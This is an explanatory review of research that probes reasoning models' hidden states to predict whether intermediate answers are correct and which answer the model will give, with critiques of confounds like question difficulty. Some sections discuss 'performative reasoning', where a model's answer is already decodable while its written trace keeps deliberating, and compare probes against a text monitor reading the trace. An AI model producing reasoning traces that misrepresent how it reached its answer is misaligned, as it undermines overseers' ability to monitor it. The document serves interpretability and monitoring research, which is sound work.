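# Reading a reasoning model's final answer from its hidden states before the model writes it

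## Probes that predict whether an intermediate answer is correct

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. When it solves a mathematics problem, it rarely stops at its first answer. In its trace, the text it writes between the question and the final answer, it often reaches a result, checks it or tries another method, and then reaches a result again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, asked whether the model's hidden states at those results differ depending on whether the result is right or wrong. Hidden states are the vectors of numbers the model computes at each of its layers for every token, a word or part of a word. Without changing the model, they trained probes, small classifiers that take these hidden states as input and output the probability that an answer is correct. Predicting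 which answer the model will give is a separate task that uses different probes.

### From trace to probe

Zhang and colleagues studied six open models. Five are Llama and Qwen models from DeepSeek's R1-Distill series, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning data from its much larger R1. The sixth, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder contest) and KnowLogic (multiple-choice logic puzzles).

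The procedure first splits each trace into paragraphs at blank lines and starts a new chunk wherever a paragraph contains one of seven expressions: "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" or "to confirm". Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the chunks and the reference answer, then extracts the intermediate answer from each chunk that has one and marks it correct or incorrect. Chunks without an answer, such as those containing only reflection, are merged with the nearest chunk that has one. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, 1,000 problems yielded 6,259 training chunks of about 615 tokens each.

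The probe's input is the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the chunk. When the merging rule adds a passage of reflection to the chunk before it, that token comes after the reflection instead of right after the answer, so the hidden state may carry information about the reflection as well as the answer.

Writing e for the hidden state, the probe computes

p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂),

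where the W and b terms are learned weights, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and σ squeezes the result into a probability. Training minimises

loss = −(1/N) Σ [wα · y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)],

with y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The factor w is the number of wrong chunks divided by the number of correct ones, and α is a tuning constant. The weighting is there because these models are mostly right. On MATH, 76.91% of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's training chunks hold a correct answer, and an unweighted probe could get a long way by leaning towards "correct". With that share w comes to about 0.30. The search over settings chose α = 2 for this model, so a correct chunk counted for roughly 0.6 of a wrong one.

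If the middle layer has size zero, the network becomes a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in e. Zhang and colleagues ranked the candidate probes by validation accuracy and, from the ten best, kept the one with the smallest middle layer. Of the 24 probes chosen this way, one for each combination of six models and four datasets, 15 were linear. Because the rule favours small probes, this count shows only that a linear probe is often among the ten best. That still means extracting the signal doesn't require a complex probe.

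### AUC, calibration and transfer

AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, tested on new questions from the dataset they were trained on, reached 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. Zhang and colleagues write that all same-dataset AUCs exceed 0.7, but the KnowLogic result is below that. The probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored above 0.9 on AIME, though on only 104 chunks from 25 problems. Exact same-dataset values for the other models appear only in a chart, because the appendix tables repeat the Llama-8B numbers in the cells where those values belong.

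Calibration is a different property. A probe is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 80%, about 80% are correct. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the two percentages, and it came out low on most combinations:

| Calibration error | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
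| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Transfer is harder, because the probe must judge questions of a kind it never saw in training. These are the AUCs for some of the crossings:

| Trained on → tested on | GSM8K → MATH | MATH → GSM8K | MATH → AIME | MATH → KnowLogic | KnowLogic → MATH | KnowLogic → GSM8K |
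| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

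Most probes trained on one mathematics dataset work well on others, but QwQ-32B's MATH probe is close to guessing on GSM8K. Transfer between logic and mathematics depends on the model. A probe trained on KnowLogic does very well on MATH for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B but poorly on GSM8K for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. Calibration suffers more than ranking. The Llama-8B probe trained on MATH still scores 0.76 at ranking AIME answers, but its calibration error there is 0.28, so its probabilities are unreliable on these harder problems. Using the probabilities, and not just the rankings, requires retraining or recalibrating the probe.

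Zhang and colleagues also tried a non-reasoning model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on MATH. Its probe did much worse, and they suggest that training on long traces strengthens the encoding of correctness. But the comparison is uneven, because the instruct model writes one short solution per problem. Its probe therefore learned from at most 1,000 finished answers, while the distilled model's probe learned from 6,259 intermediate ones. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by also scoring the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone, but the difference in training data remains, and they used only the last layer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) searched for the best layer. They got AUCs of 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B, neither a reasoning model, and 0.85 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Correctness can evidently be decoded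 without training the model on long traces.

### Before the chunk reaches its answer

The probes discussed so far read hidden states after the model has written the intermediate answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a probe could predict correctness earlier. They labeled every paragraph in a chunk by whether the chunk's upcoming answer was correct, then trained a probe on hidden states from throughout the chunk. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% at the halfway mark and 74% when 95% of the way through, with a peak of 79%. Most of the gain came in the first and last tenths of the chunk.

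A rule that calls every answer correct provides a baseline for those accuracies of 65%, 69% and 74%. The rule is right on 77% of the training chunks and probably closer to 70% of the test chunks, judging by the precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues list for their main probe. By either figure, the early probe is less accurate than the rule, and the probe halfway through the chunk is at best equally accurate.

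The probe may still have learned something. A weighted loss gives up some raw accuracy to catch more of the wrong answers, and accuracy falls further when so many chunks are correct. AUC is the fairer measure here. The blanket rule gives every chunk the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5 however many answers are correct, and AUC doesn't depend on the threshold between "correct" and "wrong". Zhang and colleagues plot an AUC curve that rises towards the end of the chunk, but the figures they discuss in the text are accuracies.

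It is also unclear what "before the answer" means when a trace contains several answers. The MATH test set has 3,380 chunks from 491 problems, about seven per problem, so about six in seven chunks come after an earlier answer in the same trace. If a later chunk rechecks an earlier answer and reaches it again, the probe can label that chunk using an answer that has already been written. Testing only the first chunks would avoid this problem, but Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test.

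Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found the same problem and changed the experiment to avoid it. Kirin tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through its layers four times, on synthetic logic questions. An audit of an earlier test found that 56% of the answers had stated the right conclusion before the probe took its reading. Kirin then used only the first 48 tokens of traces that had not yet stated any answer. The probe's AUC was 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's own token probabilities. So an early signal exists, at least on that task, but the result doesn't show that the signal concerns the answer.

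### Stopping at the first confident answer

Zhang and colleagues used their probe as an early-exit rule. In each of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's traces on MATH, capped at 10,000 tokens, they took the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold and discarded the rest of the trace. A threshold of 0.85 gave 88.2% accuracy with 24% fewer tokens. A threshold of 0.9 gave 88.6%, the same as full traces and two more correct answers on the 500-problem test set, with 19% fewer tokens. The probe also beat a rule that stops every trace after the same number of chunks. At a threshold of 0.8, the probe scored 87.4%, while the fixed rule scored about 82.5% with a similar number of tokens.

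Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, object to the token cap because 56.7% of traces exceeded it in their rerun on AIME 2025 with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The objection applies less to the published savings, which come from MATH, where the chunks of an average problem total around 4,000 tokens. Nwadike and colleagues also point out that MATH was public before these models were trained, so a probe may partly detect memorised answers.

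Even a well-calibrated probe can make confident mistakes. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a well-calibrated correctness probe on Qwen3-8B's traces for hard mathematics problems. At a cutoff of 0.5, the probe judged correct 81% of the wrong traces in which a single step had put the right answer out of reach, and 47% of those that had stayed recoverable throughout. Wrong traces were a minority, so these errors had little effect on the averages. A threshold of 0.9 would catch more of them but make traces longer. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared many stopping methods on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B and found that most of them failed mainly by stopping too soon. It also found that some traces reached a correct answer and then lost it, so letting the model continue is not always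 safer.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the token savings that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to exploit it. The claim that models encode correctness has decent support, but the claim that they fail to exploit it goes beyond the experiment. The experiment shows that a classifier trained on thousands of marked answers can find text that is dispensable on average, not that models don't use the signal when deciding to stop. A model that partly used the signal would also leave some tokens to save. Five of the six models also learned by imitating R1's traces, which gives them a reason to recheck answers that is unrelated to their confidence. One could test whether a model uses the signal by comparing the probe's scores at answers where the model stopped with its scores at answers where the model went on.

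Nwadike and colleagues trained a model of 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle with explicit backtracking. By the end of the trace, probes predicted whether its final answer was correct with an AUC of about 0.94. They then pushed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, towards "correct". The best settings on its attention heads, the parts that carry information from one token to another, fixed 5 answers out of 256 and made 3 or 4 correct ones wrong. If the activations held a useful signal that the model wasn't using, one would expect the push to help more. The null result fits better with the signal being a by-product of the computation that a probe can read, although a clumsy intervention would give the same outcome.

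### Right answer or easy question?

Models get hard questions wrong more often than easy ones, so a probe that detects only question difficulty would seem to detect correctness on any test that mixes the two.

Hidden states contain information about whether an answer will be correct before the model writes a word. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) used probes on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether a step-by-step solution would be correct. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, neither of them a reasoning model. On three sets of mathematics problems, balanced so that guessing scores 50%, the probes scored between 60% and 76.4%. BERT, a text classifier given only the words, did worse each time; on olympiad problems with Llama, it scored 69.1% to the probe's 76.4%. The models generated at temperature zero, so the question determined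 each model's solution, and the probe must have detected something about the question as that model handles it.

On the olympiad problems, the probe did no better at the end of the solution, where it scored 75.9%, than at the start. A probe can predict success from a hidden state that doesn't contain the answer, and forced answers suggest that the model had not finished its calculation at the start. A forced answer is the one the model gives when someone cuts it off and tells it to answer at once. When Afzal and colleagues stopped Llama halfway through 100 olympiad solutions, only 28 of the forced answers matched the one it gave when left to finish. Some of the mismatches were due to a crude instruction, since only 57 answers matched even at 99% of the solution.

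Predicting correctness from the question alone is harder with reasoning models, at least for linear probes. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. Between low and high effort, the AUC of their linear pre-generation probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's success rate rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so much of the information remained in a form the linear probe could not read. They also found that how hard a question is for a model differs from how hard it is for humans, and better predicts the model's failures. A study that controls for difficulty using only human ratings may therefore not remove the whole confound.

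Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, states the confound as a formula. AUC compares pairs, each with one right and one wrong attempt. Some pairs share a question and others don't, so

pooled AUC = λ × (AUC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUC between questions),

where λ is the share of pairs from the same question. A score that depends only on the question ties every pair within a question and gets exactly 0.5 there, yet it can do very well between questions. With one attempt per question λ is zero, and the pooled figure says nothing about whether the probe learned anything from the attempt itself.

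Zhang and colleagues have several chunks per question, but this hardly changes λ. If the 3,380 MATH test chunks were spread evenly, each problem would have about seven, which could form at most twelve right-wrong pairs. That gives at most about 5,900 same-question pairs out of more than two million. An uneven spread would raise the share somewhat, but almost all the comparisons behind their AUC of 0.84 on MATH are still between different questions.

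Question difficulty alone can produce scores that high. Bulut took 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 solutions and predicted whether each was correct using only the results of the other attempts at the same question, which gave an AUC of 0.873. Bulut then rebuilt an early-prediction probe on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. Four tokens into the trace, the probe's AUC was 0.849 across questions. Among attempts at the same question, measured on the 22 questions with enough successes and failures to compare, its AUC was 0.496, which is chance. A probe trained on differences within questions got no higher than 0.556.

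Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-question test would substantially shrink the results of Zhang and colleagues, but grants that their setting is different. Zhang and colleagues probe at intermediate answers, and one trace can contain both right and wrong ones. A hidden state at the end of a finished answer can hold information about that answer that a state four tokens into the trace could not. The rise in accuracy over the last tenth of a chunk also suggests that the probe detects more than the question's difficulty, which doesn't change over that span.

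Studies that compare attempts at the same question find that probes can still predict correctness, but usually only weakly. Yuan and colleagues sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems and compared the right and wrong attempts on problems that had both. In four ordinary models, the wrong attempts got higher error scores, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the right attempts got higher error scores, but only 14 problems had mixed outcomes, which is too few to draw a conclusion. They also had a probe choose among twelve attempts by Qwen2.5-3B at the same question, where knowing the question's difficulty doesn't help. It picked a correct attempt 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.

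Kirin's result is more favourable. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt at the same question, the early probe scored the right attempt higher 74% of the time. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the signal was also in the visible text. The test on GSM8K was inconclusive.

Subhnil and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison on reasoning models, using 144,000 traces each from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Their probe reached an AUC of 0.81 on both models, while a classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model verified or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. After they removed the influence of five variables, among them trace length and problem difficulty, the probe's AUC dropped to 0.73 and 0.72. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested predictions made before the model answered,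 on tasks that required reasoning from given premises. Four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every hidden-state probe when tested on new kinds of data.

Question difficulty explains much of the published AUCs, but not all of them. It also matters for early exit, because a probe that detected only difficulty would still save tokens by stopping early on easy questions, where the first answer is usually right, and letting the model continue on hard ones. The fixed rule that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison can't do this, because it stops every trace after the same number of chunks. A more informative baseline would set the number of chunks for each trace from the question alone.

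## Probes that predict which answer the model will give

Researchers can track a model's answer through a reasoning trace, and not just its correctness, by training a probe to predict the option the model eventually chooses. Multiple-choice questions suit this well because the probe only has to pick one of a few letters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on two large open reasoning models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 (the May 2025 version) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Their questions came from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of a broad exam that mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

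On MMLU, a probe can often predict R1's final answer from the start of the trace, while R1 is still comparing the options in writing. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer becomes decodable, or predictable by a probe, much more gradually. Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU pattern performative reasoning, meaning that the model is already strongly confident, as measured by the probe, but keeps writing without revealing this. They don't use the term to imply deception.

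### Pooling over the whole trace

The probe takes one layer's hidden states for every token written so far, h₁ to h_T, and computes

aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

z = Σₜ aₜ V hₜ,

where q is a learned vector and V is a learned matrix with one row per answer option. V hₜ gives each token four scores, one per option. The weights aₜ add up to 1 and set how much each token's scores count. A softmax then turns the four totals in z into probabilities. Researchers call this an attention probe because it learns which tokens to attend to.

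Boppana and colleagues trained one probe per layer to predict the model's eventual answer. They cut each training trace at a random point so that the probes would work on prefixes of any length. At test time they ran each probe on every prefix, which gives a probability for each option at every point in the trace.

On 528 held-out MMLU questions, the best probe's prediction matched R1's final answer 87.98% of the time, averaged over all positions in a trace and then over questions. The last part of a trace may state the answer in plain text, but that part alone can't account for the average. To reach 88%, a probe that guessed at 25% accuracy and then became perfect would have to switch within the first 16% of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, the best probes scored 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS, which by the same arithmetic puts the switch at 43% and 66% of the way through. The MMLU figure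 is slightly inflated because it comes from the layer and training settings that did best on the test questions.

The probes tested on GPQA are also at a disadvantage because they were trained only on MMLU. Boppana and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning them on about 20 GPQA questions and found almost no improvement. But they used a learning rate of 0.00001, at which probes trained from scratch on MMLU had done no better than chance. Fine-tuning on so few examples at that rate could hardly have changed the probes, so part of the difference between the datasets may come from imperfect transfer.

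A linear probe that reads one token at a time scored only 31.85% on MMLU. Boppana and colleagues infer that the model doesn't keep its answer available at every token, and that a probe has to find the tokens that contain the information. The attention probe's calculation is linear once its weights are set, but those weights depend on all the hidden states through a softmax. The probe's result therefore doesn't show that the answer is "linearly readable" in the sense that one can compute it as a weighted sum of the numbers in an arbitrary hidden state.

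A linear probe may be enough at a well-chosen token. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso predicted the answers of instruction-tuned models with linear probes at the last token before the reasoning. The correctness probes of Zhang and colleagues, many of them linear, also read a chosen position, the end of a chunk containing an answer. The linear probe's 31.85% accuracy in Boppana and colleagues' work may also be too low, because they gave it the settings that had worked best for the attention probe. The attention probe's accuracy ranged from 25% to 88% across their settings, so the linear probe might have done better with settings chosen for it.

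Another attention probe, trained on random labels, scored 28.24%. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that their probe reads out information already present in the model rather than working out the answer itself. The control is too weak to show this, because any classifier trained on random labels would fail on new questions, even one capable of solving them.

### Comparing the probe with the text

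Predicting the answer early from the hidden states is only interesting if the text hasn't already revealed it. Boppana and colleagues therefore compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the final answer from the same partial trace.

The researchers forced an answer from R1 by closing the reasoning section, writing the opening of the answer field and reading the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as the next token. This method needs no training and lets the model combine information from all its layers, while the probe uses only one.

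The other method used a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a text monitor. It received the question, the options and the trace so far, and had to name the option the model seemed likely to choose or reply "N/A". It was instructed not to solve the question, to treat a review of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" rather than guess early.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were far ahead of the monitor at the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this by fitting a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, taking the slopes at intervals of 5% of the trace and averaging the difference between the monitor's slope and the other method's:

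| Difference in slope | Probe vs monitor | Forced answer vs monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The average slope of a curve over the whole trace is its final value minus its starting value. If the differences are averaged with their signs, 0.417 means that the monitor gained about 42 percentage points more than the probe between the start and the end. If both finish at about the same accuracy, the probe started about 42 points ahead.

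A score near zero is easier to misread, because a probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also score zero. R1's 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond shows that the two curves rose by about the same amount, but not whether the probe had a constant lead. The probe, the forced answer or both started above chance there, although Boppana and colleagues describe all three methods as starting around chance. They report that the probe and the forced answer were both wrong on 40% of questions at the beginning, whereas two methods at 25% accuracy would both be wrong on at least half.

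The contrast between the datasets is also weaker for GPT-OSS, whose score on GPQA-Diamond is about half its score on MMLU. Its traces have fewer steps, which makes the curves noisier, but the clear split between recall and reasoning comes mainly from R1. The split doesn't depend on how well the probe transfers, because it also appears in the forced answers.

The monitor's instructions affect the size of the gap. A capable reader who was free to solve the question could often name R1's answer from the question alone, because R1 gets most MMLU questions right. The gap therefore measures when the trace starts to indicate an answer, and is a poor measure of how early an outsider could predict it. When the trace starts to indicate an answer is still what matters to anyone who wants to use it as a record of how R1 reached that answer. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned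 over 90% probability to one option before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed steady.

### Larger models are readable earlier

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models from the R1-Distill series. The best probe's accuracy, again averaged over the whole trace, rose with size:

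| Model | Parameters | Probe accuracy on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 55.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 64.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 71.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 88.0% |

The probe's lead over the monitor was also smaller for the small models, especially in the first half of the trace. The paper's explanation is that the same question is harder for a small model, which has to work out an answer that a large model can recall. This explanation fits the difference between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, since in both comparisons the answer becomes decodable later when the question is harder for the model.

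The evidence for a size effect is weaker than it looks in the table. R1 differs from the distilled models in architecture and training as well as size, so the largest step, from 73% to 88%, can't be attributed to size alone. Probe training was also unstable. For the 14-billion-parameter model, probes at most layers failed altogether, and Boppana and colleagues suspect this had more to do with how the probes were trained than with the layers.

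Forced answers don't resolve this question because their accuracy unexpectedly fell during the second half of the trace in the two larger distilled models, while the probe's did not. Cutting the trace off abruptly may make these models choose whichever option they were discussing. The test excluded GPQA-Diamond because it was too hard for the small models, so it doesn't show whether size matters in the same way for multi-step questions.

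### Stopping at a confidence threshold

If the probe is confident early and usually right, one can stop the trace and use its prediction. In their early-exit rule, Zhang and colleagues instead wait for the model to write an answer and then evaluate it. The probe can supply an answer before the model has written one, but only when the options are fixed in advance.

Boppana and colleagues first checked whether the probe's confidence matched its accuracy. For R1, the two matched closely on both MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, although the probe wasn't trained on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the probe was well calibrated on MMLU but overconfident on GPQA-Diamond. The researchers then stopped each trace as soon as the probe's confidence in its leading option passed a threshold, and compared that option with the correct answer.

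The savings depend heavily on the threshold, and the published figures need to be read with it. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond at "similar accuracy", with no threshold. The body gives 68% and 50%, but at different thresholds. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* page, a summary by the company where most of the authors work, adds a GPQA-Diamond result at the stricter one:

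| R1 on | Threshold | Tokens saved | Accuracy, as a share of the full trace's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 95% | 68% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 80% | 50% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 95% | 33% | 101% |

At the same 95% threshold, the probe saves about twice as much on MMLU as on GPQA-Diamond. The abstract's 30% is close to the 95% result for GPQA-Diamond. Its 80% for MMLU presumably comes from a looser threshold, but the abstract doesn't give the resulting loss of accuracy. The apparent improvement to 101% is too small to rely on, because it amounts to one more correct answer on a test set of 157 questions. For GPT-OSS, Goodfire lists savings of 61% on MMLU with 95% of the accuracy retained, and 26% on GPQA-Diamond with 98% retained.

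Exiting early can lock in a mistake even when the probe is confident. In one trace, R1 was asked what a print statement would output in Python 3. It started by treating the statement as Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the matching option rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 noted the difference between the versions, and the probe switched to another option. A 90% threshold would have stopped R1 before this correction. Such cases are rare enough on MMLU that exiting at this threshold loses only 3% of the accuracy, but in these cases R1 needed the later text to correct its answer. Boppana and colleagues also found about half as many reconsiderations per step in traces where the probe stayed confident throughout.

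### Agreement step by step in nine models

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026, presented at ICML), Li, Yang and colleagues looked for the same mismatch in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Only some are reasoning models, including three R1 distillations. The others include ordinary instruction-tuned models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to reason step by step.

Li and colleagues used the logit lens instead of training a probe on the model's answers. The logit lens passes a hidden state from some layer straight through the model's output stage, skipping the remaining layers, to get a probability for every possible next token. They counted the model as committed at a step if the token for the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text by then. Their agreement score is the share of steps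 at which these two yes-or-no labels match.

Suppose a trace has ten steps, the lens crosses the threshold at step 3, and the text reaches the answer at step 8. The labels differ at steps 3 to 7, so agreement is 50%. Agreement is also 50% if the text reaches the answer at step 3 and the lens crosses the threshold at step 8, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

Averaged over all models and seven benchmarks, agreement was 61.9%. The benchmarks differ far more than the models do:

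| Benchmark | Mean over nine models | Lowest and highest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProsQA (finding a path in a graph) | 0.27 | 0.044, 0.365 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 0.52 | 0.128, 0.916 |
| MATH-500 | 0.61 | 0.526, 0.738 |
| PrOntoQA (formal logic) | 0.68 | 0.495, 0.914 |
| BBH, logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.486, 0.871 |
| BBH, tracking shuffled objects | 0.75 | 0.508, 0.896 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.78 | 0.695, 0.812 |

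The high score for GPQA-Diamond agrees with Boppana and colleagues, who found that text and hidden states moved together there in R1. On MMLU-Pro, however, Li and colleagues report that the text tends to reach the answer before the logit lens does, the reverse of the attention-probe result on MMLU. This may be because the logit lens detects what the model is about to write. In the middle of a sentence about history, the next token is unlikely to be an answer letter, even if a trained probe could find the letter in the same hidden states.

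The scores on MMLU-Pro are also suspiciously uneven. Qwen2.5 scores 0.895 at 7 billion parameters, 0.193 at 14 billion and 0.897 at 32 billion. All nine models score either about 0.9 or at most 0.25. Differences in how the models phrase their answers could produce such a split, but differences in when they decide are unlikely to.

Because the lens tracks the correct answer, the score also doesn't reflect the model's choice when that choice is wrong. A model that settles early on a wrong option counts as uncommitted throughout. If its trace also never mentions the correct answer, every step counts as agreement.

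Li and colleagues also classify the mismatches, and they describe 58% of the events they detected as text that continues after the model has committed. Their rule for this category is broader than that description. It covers any mismatched step at which the lens's probability barely moves, including a step where the text has already mentioned the answer and the lens's probability stays low. About 85% of these events came from traces in which the lens did not lead the text by two steps or more. If the model had committed early and then written a long stretch of text before stating the answer, the lens would have had such a lead. Much of the 58% must therefore come from something else, such as a lens that lags behind the text or an answer the trace never spells out.

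Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, agreement was lower where reasoning raised accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42. This seems to contradict the idea that early commitment goes with easy questions, but without the ProsQA benchmark the correlation is +0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The models almost never answered ProsQA questions correctly without reasoning, but got more than 94% right with it. Yet Li and colleagues find that the lens often favours the correct answer well before the text does. This is puzzling, because a model that had worked out the answer at the start should be able to give it when asked directly. Perhaps the lens detects something weaker than a usable answer, such as a higher probability for a word already mentioned in the question.

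The 61.9% figure suggests that the time a model writes an answer is a poor guide to when that answer becomes visible in its hidden states. It doesn't show that the hidden states are ahead of the text in all the remaining steps, or that models finish thinking with 38% of their reasoning left to write.

### Forecasts that hardly change

Multiple-choice tests give the model a short list of answers, so a vague leaning may be enough to pick one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer in their own words. The two models, called Eternis-Forecaster, have 8 and 32 billion parameters and were trained by reinforcement learning to predict real events. Each prompt contains a question about the future and news articles that may be relevant.

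To find out how much reasoning changes the answer, the researchers gave the 32-billion-parameter model an empty reasoning section and made it answer at once. They compared this forced answer with the model's most common answer when it reasoned freely, using ten runs of each kind per question. The two matched on 67% of test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets taken from Al Jazeera's news coverage.

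Free-form forecasts vary between runs even when the model reasons, so a 67% match is not necessarily low for an answer that is supposedly fixed in advance. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of runs giving the most common answer was 66% at the lowest sampling temperature and lower at higher temperatures. If the larger model behaves similarly, its answer without reasoning matches its most common answer about as often as a single reasoned answer does.

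Reasoning made little difference to the other things they measured:

- Stated confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the test questions.
- Accuracy was 1.9 percentage points higher with reasoning, and the gain shrank on the two news sets.
- Where the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and arrived at the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

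Reasoning did concentrate probability on the leading candidate, which had a higher probability after the trace than before it on two thirds of the questions. Sarfati and colleagues used this to save tokens by letting the model answer immediately when its forced answers clustered on one candidate and reason when they were spread out. This cut token use by 30–47% without losing accuracy.

These results come from forced answers. The study's probes predict whether the forecast will be correct, not which answer the model will give. On the 8-billion-parameter model, they reached an AUC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, and a probe late in the trace did no better. Afzal and colleagues found a similar result on olympiad problems, where a probe predicted success equally well before and after the solution.

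The task helps explain why so much is fixed in advance. The 8-billion-parameter model was correct 86–94% of the time when the articles in the prompt mentioned the right answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't. Much of the task is finding a candidate answer in the prompt, which the model can do while reading. If no article contains the answer, further reasoning adds no new information about the future.

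### Answers that appear only at the end

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach an apparently opposite conclusion. They tested models on 12 tasks and argue that the models have a "myopic" horizon, in that precise answers become decodable only in the last step or two of the reasoning.

Their probe predicts the final answer from a single hidden state. It multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix A that squeezes it to 256 numbers, applies a smooth non-linear function and expands the result with a second matrix B:

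h̃ = GELU(hA)B.

The model's own unchanged output layer then turns h̃ into probabilities over tokens. The final answers come from a set of 20 tokens, such as option letters and "even" and "odd". Xu and colleagues trained one such probe for each layer of Qwen3-32B, a general reasoning model, and of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained the Qwen2.5 model on these tasks by reinforcement learning to make its reasoning short and decisive, and they regard it as an upper bound on how far ahead a model might plan.

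The clearest case is Parity, in which the model must say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models count through the digits one by one. These are the probe's results immediately after each of the last four, where 0.5 is a guess:

| Digits still to count | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
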